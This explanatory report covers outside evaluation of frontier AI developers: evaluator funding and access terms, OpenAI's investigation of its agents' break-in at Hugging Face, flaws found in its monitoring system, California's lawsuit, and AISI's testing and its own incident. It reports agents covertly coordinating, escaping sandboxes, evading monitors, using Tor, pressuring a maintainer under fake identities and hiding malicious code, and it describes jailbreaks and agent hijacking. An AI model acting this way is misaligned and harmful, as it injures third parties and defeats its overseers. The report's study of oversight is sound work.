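Suppose four developers have annual revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion, and each pays 0.3% of that into the fund, which would receive $300 million a year, half of it from the largest developer. If an evaluator published a damaging report on that developer, the developer would still owe its $150 million, and the fund could keep paying the evaluator or assign the evaluator to another company. If the developer paid the evaluator directly, it could decline to renew the contract, and the evaluator would lose the income.

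The contributions would have to be compulsory, or at least hard to withdraw. In a voluntary fund, the largest developer in the example could threaten to withdraw its half of the budget. A developer that never joined would avoid both the cost and the scrutiny, and might still benefit from public trust that the others had paid for.

Even with a fund, someone would have to choose the evaluator. If developers picked from an approved list, evaluators would still have a reason to please the developers that might pick them next. The fund's board could choose instead, but if developers appointed the board, they might collectively prefer lenient evaluators. Assigning qualified evaluators at random would prevent favouritism. Researchers tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, who were also paid centrally. But there are only a handful of qualified organisations, so the same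 few teams might repeatedly be sent to rival developers, which want to protect their secrets.

Developers are already worried, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would prevent an evaluator's staff from working inside two developers at once. That would make Accenture's freedom to serve other developers less valuable, though a company of its size could assign separate teams more easily than METR could.

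A fund also can't remove an evaluator's other business interests. If a fund, rather than Anthropic, paid Accenture, Accenture would still lose Claude sales after a damaging report. The fund would therefore need its own rule against evaluators with significant business ties, and enough money to train people who have none. Paying into a fund also wouldn't oblige a developer to give evaluators access or let them publish.

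Government funding would avoid some of these problems, because a government could choose the evaluators and require developers to give them access, but the work would then depend on government budgets and priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs a viable business model, and neither philanthropy nor direct payment now looks like a good one for the whole industry.

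### Accenture's work and the other evaluators since September

METR had its employee-like access by mid-October, although Accenture's agreement had promised such access first. Anthropic's other partnerships, including Accenture's, were still at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Anthropic was developing three tiers:

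| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, but it still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories. If METR's researchers think a redaction is excessive, they can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are considerably better than earlier ones. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

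SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological dangers, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has published a trial review of the previous report. Anthropic may later give it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic was also negotiating with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked in July.

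Less is public about Accenture, but Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluation firms while they learn how its models work. That seems to include Accenture, although Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Requiring approval at first might prevent honest mistakes about an unfamiliar system, but it would also mean that Accenture, the evaluator with the clearest commercial reason to be lenient, needs Anthropic's permission to publish criticism. Accenture does not appear to have published any findings about Claude by early December 2026.

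Other evaluators could make Accenture's conflict of interest less dangerous. In the invented example, the evaluator stops gaining from leniency once the chance of exposure rises above about 7%. A second team examining the same model might well raise the chance that far, but only if it sees the same evidence and can publish its findings. METR's access and publication rights make it the obvious candidate. Anthropic could also give Accenture the work that best suits its interests, such as testing how safeguards perform in ordinary businesses, and leave judgements about catastrophic risks to evaluators that don't sell Claude services.

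Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that the law require them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the original commitment excellent but argued that developers, including Anthropic, were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised. He blamed the cost and inconvenience of protecting trade secrets, which he said affect even well-meaning companies. METR was not given details of the models' design, which supports his view. Anthropic says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, but it makes that judgment itself.

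## OpenAI's outside investigators and embedded evaluators

When Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, outsiders had already worked inside OpenAI twice that summer. They first investigated a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents, then tested the software that monitors such agents. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators for more permanent access. Each time, OpenAI controlled what the outsiders could examine and much of what they could publish.

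### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, they spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking exercises. Hugging Face apparently noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before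 OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

### Six days of investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, since the agents that began cheating had usually received impossible tasks, though it could shift some of the blame to the people who designed ExploitGym.

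Under the agreed scope, the investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had handled the incident, or whether its planned repairs would help. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators did not look into the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

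The August report was only a first step toward the investigation METR proposed, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would also trace the misbehaviour to particular stages of training and assess whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months, though a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

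OpenAI at first offered the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions about the data and noted its gaps in their private drafts, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and more complete search. The investigators estimated that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI filled most of the gaps before publication, which is a good argument for letting investigators write about what they did not receive.

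They still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the internal model that was mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigators also had very little time for so much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need some 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. So the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent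 at all* (2026). METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for this analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would tell readers where it had removed something. They also stated, as METR had in its Frontier Risk Report, that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they noted. OpenAI commented on the draft, and in response the investigators corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis and tone.

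Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious accident, and that this concern had influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stood by their conclusions.

Some readers were much harsher in their public comments. One argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent if the company being investigated could redact the text and refuse to invite the investigators back. Others objected to the small team, the choice of dates and the use of Sol. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when their first access proved insufficient.

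The investigators were more independent of OpenAI than their investigation was. OpenAI did not pay them or write their conclusions, and they published facts that embarrassed it, including the number of agents that had joined the attack. But OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions and held nearly all the evidence. The investigators therefore could not find out whether OpenAI had been careless, which is what the public most needed to know. A government accident investigator with the power to demand evidence could have asked about this without OpenAI's agreement.

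### A deeper look at the monitoring system

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring system in a pilot of embedded evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses that could have let AI agents escape monitoring or bypass security limits.

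OpenAI received a 61-page report on these weaknesses. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. In the Hugging Face report, by contrast, the investigators told readers whether anything important was missing. The pilot's researchers accepted tighter limits on what they could disclose in exchange for a close view of OpenAI's code.

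Secrecy about a weakness makes sense until the developer has repaired it, because the details would help an attacker. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use. That removes much of the reason for secrecy, but neither organisation had verified the repairs, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement. A short return visit might have been enough to check the repairs, and the terms of the next pilot could require one.

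The findings apply to the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the pilot. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

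Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.

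Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went further, but the company has not said publicly what else they did.

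An outsider cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, and Korbak's job presumably did not entitle him to tell METR everything. But OpenAI could have told the three privately, in writing, what they had done wrong. If Korbak's account is accurate, it did not do so for him.

The effect on other employees is nearly the same whichever account is true. OpenAI employees who talk to evaluators now know that three colleagues lost their jobs, apparently in part over contact with an evaluator, but not which remark or document was the problem, so their safest course is to say as little as possible. The three researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. Nobody has measured the effect. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work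 with outside researchers.

Evaluators rely heavily on staff speaking openly. The Hugging Face investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them. Such questions help an evaluator learn what is missing from the data, but a nervous employee may not answer them fully. OpenAI could easily reduce this fear by giving its staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

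### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal computations of AI models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers.

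The terms differ considerably. thezvi quotes many of them, and Apollo Research and Transluce give their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. In METR's column, reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
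|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs by looking inside the model |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
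| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings as the work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
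| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's standing policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear |

Some of these terms are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, and can take disputes there. The committee is still part of OpenAI, but it can halt a release and can act on evidence that the public will never see.

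The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish what it finds. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from an internal model, which produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last set that OpenAI supplied. A similar ban in August would have removed most of that report.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. The agreement instead covers a single training run, which OpenAI selected, though METR can set its own priorities within it. This run may be a sensible place to start, because it is OpenAI's largest so far and the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed something. But finding no misbehaviour in it would reveal little about the other runs.

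### What Apollo may publish from conversations

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement lets Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines but Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, Apollo can still publish it, subject to redactions. If there are no such records, readers will learn that OpenAI refused an attestation and that this weakened some conclusion, but they probably won't learn about the monitor.

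This rule has a sound basis, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a published error could unfairly damage the company. A careful investigator would want a second source anyway. But some of the most useful things employees know were never written down, and OpenAI itself may be the only second source for them.

The rule could also make employees less willing to talk. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that someone has mentioned the subject, and it might guess who, since it chose the employees Apollo may interview. Employees who aren't on the list have even less privacy. If one approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo is therefore nearly useless as a confidential channel for worried employees,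 and few are likely to risk using it after the October dismissals.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. A deadline for attestations would help, as would requiring OpenAI to give a reason when it declines one.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo altogether because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. This limit on OpenAI is welcome but hard to enforce, because almost any internal document about a model contains some intellectual property, and Apollo cannot check OpenAI's reason without seeing the document.

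### Goodfire's ties to two developers

Goodfire has connections with both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, which invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its valuation in February, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a report by The Information. Altman took part in the discussions, which ended without a deal because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

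Anthropic's investment is probably too small to affect Goodfire's judgement of OpenAI. The takeover talks are a bigger concern, because Goodfire's owners have a reason to please OpenAI if they think it might make another offer or become a large customer. Goodfire's plan to sell to several developers would also conflict with the condition on other business in September's open letter.

thezvi remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and this seems right. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training that ordinary monitoring would miss. That could make the models safer. But OpenAI shouldn't count it as an outside check, any more than a factory would count the engineers who repair its machines as safety inspectors.

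### How far the access is from an employee's

In October, METR wrote that an evaluator of unreleased models would ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. The November agreements don't provide this. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who learns from Slack that a colleague is worried about a test can ask about it, but an assessor who has only a list of approved contacts must already know what to ask for.

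thezvi raises another objection, which may be more important. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which Amodei had listed among the main tasks of embedded evaluators. Apollo, METR and Goodfire will study models, and Transluce will study tests. OpenAI could break a promise about its safety procedures without any of them having a reason to notice.

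Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the agreements, saying they gave deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. This defense has some merit. OpenAI's own employees don't have unlimited access either, as the encrypted model shows, and it is reasonable to start with a narrow task when outsiders are about to see a company's secrets. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, also thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

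But Altman promised more than a narrow first step, and OpenAI could let an assessor read Slack without an industry standard. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. Transluce's second assessment, which should bring broader access in early 2027, will be an early sign of whether it intends to.

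### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced the agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or threatened a considerable number of people and that its social value did not outweigh the harm.

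Bonta said that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, and alleged that before the attack the company had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real companies, which might show that the problem is hard but does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

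The complaint also covers the wider pattern of incidents, which METR and Redwood could not examine. It states that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. Both counts are OpenAI's own, and most of the incidents may not have involved an attack on anyone. Still, the difference suggests that a state with subpoena power can learn things that investigators invited by the company cannot.

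On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If this is accurate, the procedure for acting on the monitor's warning failed even though the monitor worked. None of the November agreements clearly covers that procedure.

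California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court found 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing that METR and Redwood used in their six-day investigation. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the attack, the total would rise to $88 million, less than 2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost more.

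A court order could matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI can ignore an evaluator's recommendation, but it would be legally required to follow a court order.

The lawsuit may make developers less willing to invite outside investigators. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, the figure Wijk and colleagues had published with OpenAI's cooperation. The state could have obtained that figure directly from OpenAI. But if a voluntary report can help the other side in court, a developer's lawyers may well advise against cooperating with another. If the law required an outside investigation after every serious incident, developers could not refuse one.

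The case was still at the stage of allegations in mid-November, and no court had ruled on either claim.

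## Governments that depend on developers and contractors for AI testing

Because a state can demand evidence, California learned of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Most government bodies that test AI models lack this power, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Governments also buy testing expertise and AI systems from private firms because they have too little of either themselves. Public bodies therefore need the goodwill of the industry they are supposed to check.

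### Access by agreement

The American arrangement dates from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed in a memorandum to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK's AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute. The two institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 together.

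The British government has since signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. AISI says all of them include commitments to work with it. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. But a developer can keep such a commitment and still decide which version of a model AISI sees, and for how long. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its collaborations voluntary and credits the developers with providing the "in-depth model access necessary to carry out this work".

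Developers can also suspend outside testing, as Anthropic did with hacking tests of its unreleased models after the accidents of July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause was sensible, but Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission, and a developer with worse motives could do the same.

A government that lost its access could still test models that developers publish for download, as AISI and CAISI jointly did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. But AISI found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That is a long delay, because AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. The government could also test closed models once they went on sale, but the public versions have filters that would hide much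 of what the models can do.

### What the institutes found in 2025

Voluntary access worked well in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects, one with each institute.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and attacked the released version in July to look for security flaws. It found two that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

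AISI spent several months attacking the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also stopped banning AISI's accounts for suspicious behaviour. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again.

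AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its filters, and others exposed settings that let dangerous material through unchecked. By the end, a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards for many requests) required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. AISI agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

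Most of these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success, but NIST (2025) confirms that CAISI's research led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The projects are also the best argument for voluntary access, because a law could force a developer to hand over a finished model but could hardly force engineers to build special test versions and discuss them every week.

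However, OpenAI had considerable influence over the tests. Its policies defined what counted as biological misuse when AISI tested the safeguards. If the policies allowed a request that a biologist would consider dangerous, a model that answered it would not have failed the test.

### A repair that AISI could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 before AISI could verify its safeguards. Both institutes had received a near-final version and one that refused fewer hacking requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and GPT-5.4 had never completed it. AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once inside.

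OpenAI planned to offer the model to the public anyway and rely on safeguards to reserve its most dangerous skills for vetted security professionals. In six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

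OpenAI also hired or invited outside attackers, and it reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that these campaigns had found and verified. This is reassuring about known attacks, but it reveals little about how long an expert would need to find a new one, which AISI had measured on the earlier version.

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the repairs might have worked and that OpenAI's account monitoring gave further protection. But he thought testing is of limited use if the tester can't verify the result and the company can ignore the tester.

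Hashim is right about verification, though AISI's work did lead OpenAI to improve the safeguards, and OpenAI itself disclosed the failed check. The configuration problem may well have been an honest mistake, but OpenAI had no obligation to correct it before the launch. Since AISI had found the first jailbreak in six hours, a second attempt on a working version might have delayed the release by only a few days. The access agreements could guarantee AISI a minimum number of days to test the final safeguards whenever it has found a serious weakness.

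### AISI's own accident

In July 2026 AISI's tests caused the kind of incident such tests are meant to prevent. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must break into one machine after another. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

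In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, as described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026):

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

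One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The model also put a server containing attack code on the open internet, though the attack didn't work.

Agents misbehaved in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, whereas Irregular reported a rate below one in 10,000 for its own tests. The rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted actions such as opening accounts with outside services, while Irregular described much narrower incidents. The ten runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left. But the gap is so large that AISI's test conditions probably explain part of it.

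AISI identified several such conditions. It had not told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the mistake only partly explains the behavior. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider.

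The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons.

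The response was quick, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. An agent that had not used Tor might have continued longer. AISI found no resulting harm, largely because a human maintainer rejected the malicious code and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment.

AISI made the incident public a week after discovering it, much sooner than Google disclosed its own incident. But AISI was slow to tell the developers. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, the day before the announcement. If AISI had told OpenAI on 28 July, OpenAI could have warned its other testers six days earlier.

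AISI promised to narrow internet access for its cyber ranges, require a justification each time it grants access, and add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also said it would check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and search past tests for similar behaviour. By 1 October it had made some security changes, and others were still to come. It had also built a simulation of this kind of attack, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

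### Who answers for a public tester

If a maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have spread to everyone who used the software. AISI said in its announcement that it had contacted the affected people and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. The announcement does not mention compensation.

People in Britain can generally sue the British government, including AISI, for negligence much as they could sue a company. They would have to prove that AISI had been careless, and AISI could reply that open internet access was common practice in such tests. Victims abroad would probably find it harder to sue, because courts often give foreign states immunity. Many of the victims could well be foreign, since open-source software has users everywhere.

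A government can pay victims far larger damages than a small contractor such as Irregular can. But taxpayers would fund those damages, so the prospect of paying them gives AISI's staff less reason to be careful than it gives the owners of a private firm. AISI's need for access may be a stronger incentive, because developers are unlikely to keep lending unfiltered models to an institute that lets the models attack third parties. The same need could make AISI reluctant to criticise developers, though its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is evidence that it does look for results that embarrass them.

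The developers might share the liability, since they supplied the models and agreed to switch off the filters. The memoranda could settle this in advance. The government could promise to compensate anyone its tests harm, without requiring proof of negligence, and then recover part of the money from the developer if the model had behaved in a way the developer should have prevented. However, AISI would struggle to separate the effects of its test design from those of the models' persistence, since it blames both. Anthropic announced in September that it planned to examine the records itself.

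AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. METR has the right skills, but it would be reviewing one of its own donors. A body without financial ties to AISI, such as a parliamentary committee with its own technical advisers, would be better placed to judge whether AISI had been negligent.

### The European AI Office buys its expertise

The European AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. Unlike AISI, it has the legal power to demand access to a model, but it relies on outsiders for much of the specialist testing. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots. Five covered types of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and broader risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents.

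AISI's budget for a single year is roughly eight times the value of these contracts, although they are only part of what the Commission spends on AI oversight.

Buying expertise makes sense for a new regulator, because recruiting specialists in virology, hacking and AI deception would take years and a contractor can start much sooner. But the organisations that know most about testing frontier models usually learned it by working with the developers. METR gives the office technical assistance, but its other work depends on the goodwill of the developers that the office regulates. Irregular tests models for developers and has also done research with AISI on how to measure hacking ability. Scale AI, the American government's chosen evaluator, also worked for developers.

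An adviser who works for both governments and developers could favour the developers through choices that look purely technical. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A regulator that makes 10 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, compared with about 87% for 200 attempts. An adviser who recommends 10 attempts can defend the choice as cheaper and quicker, and few people outside the field would notice how much it helps the developer.

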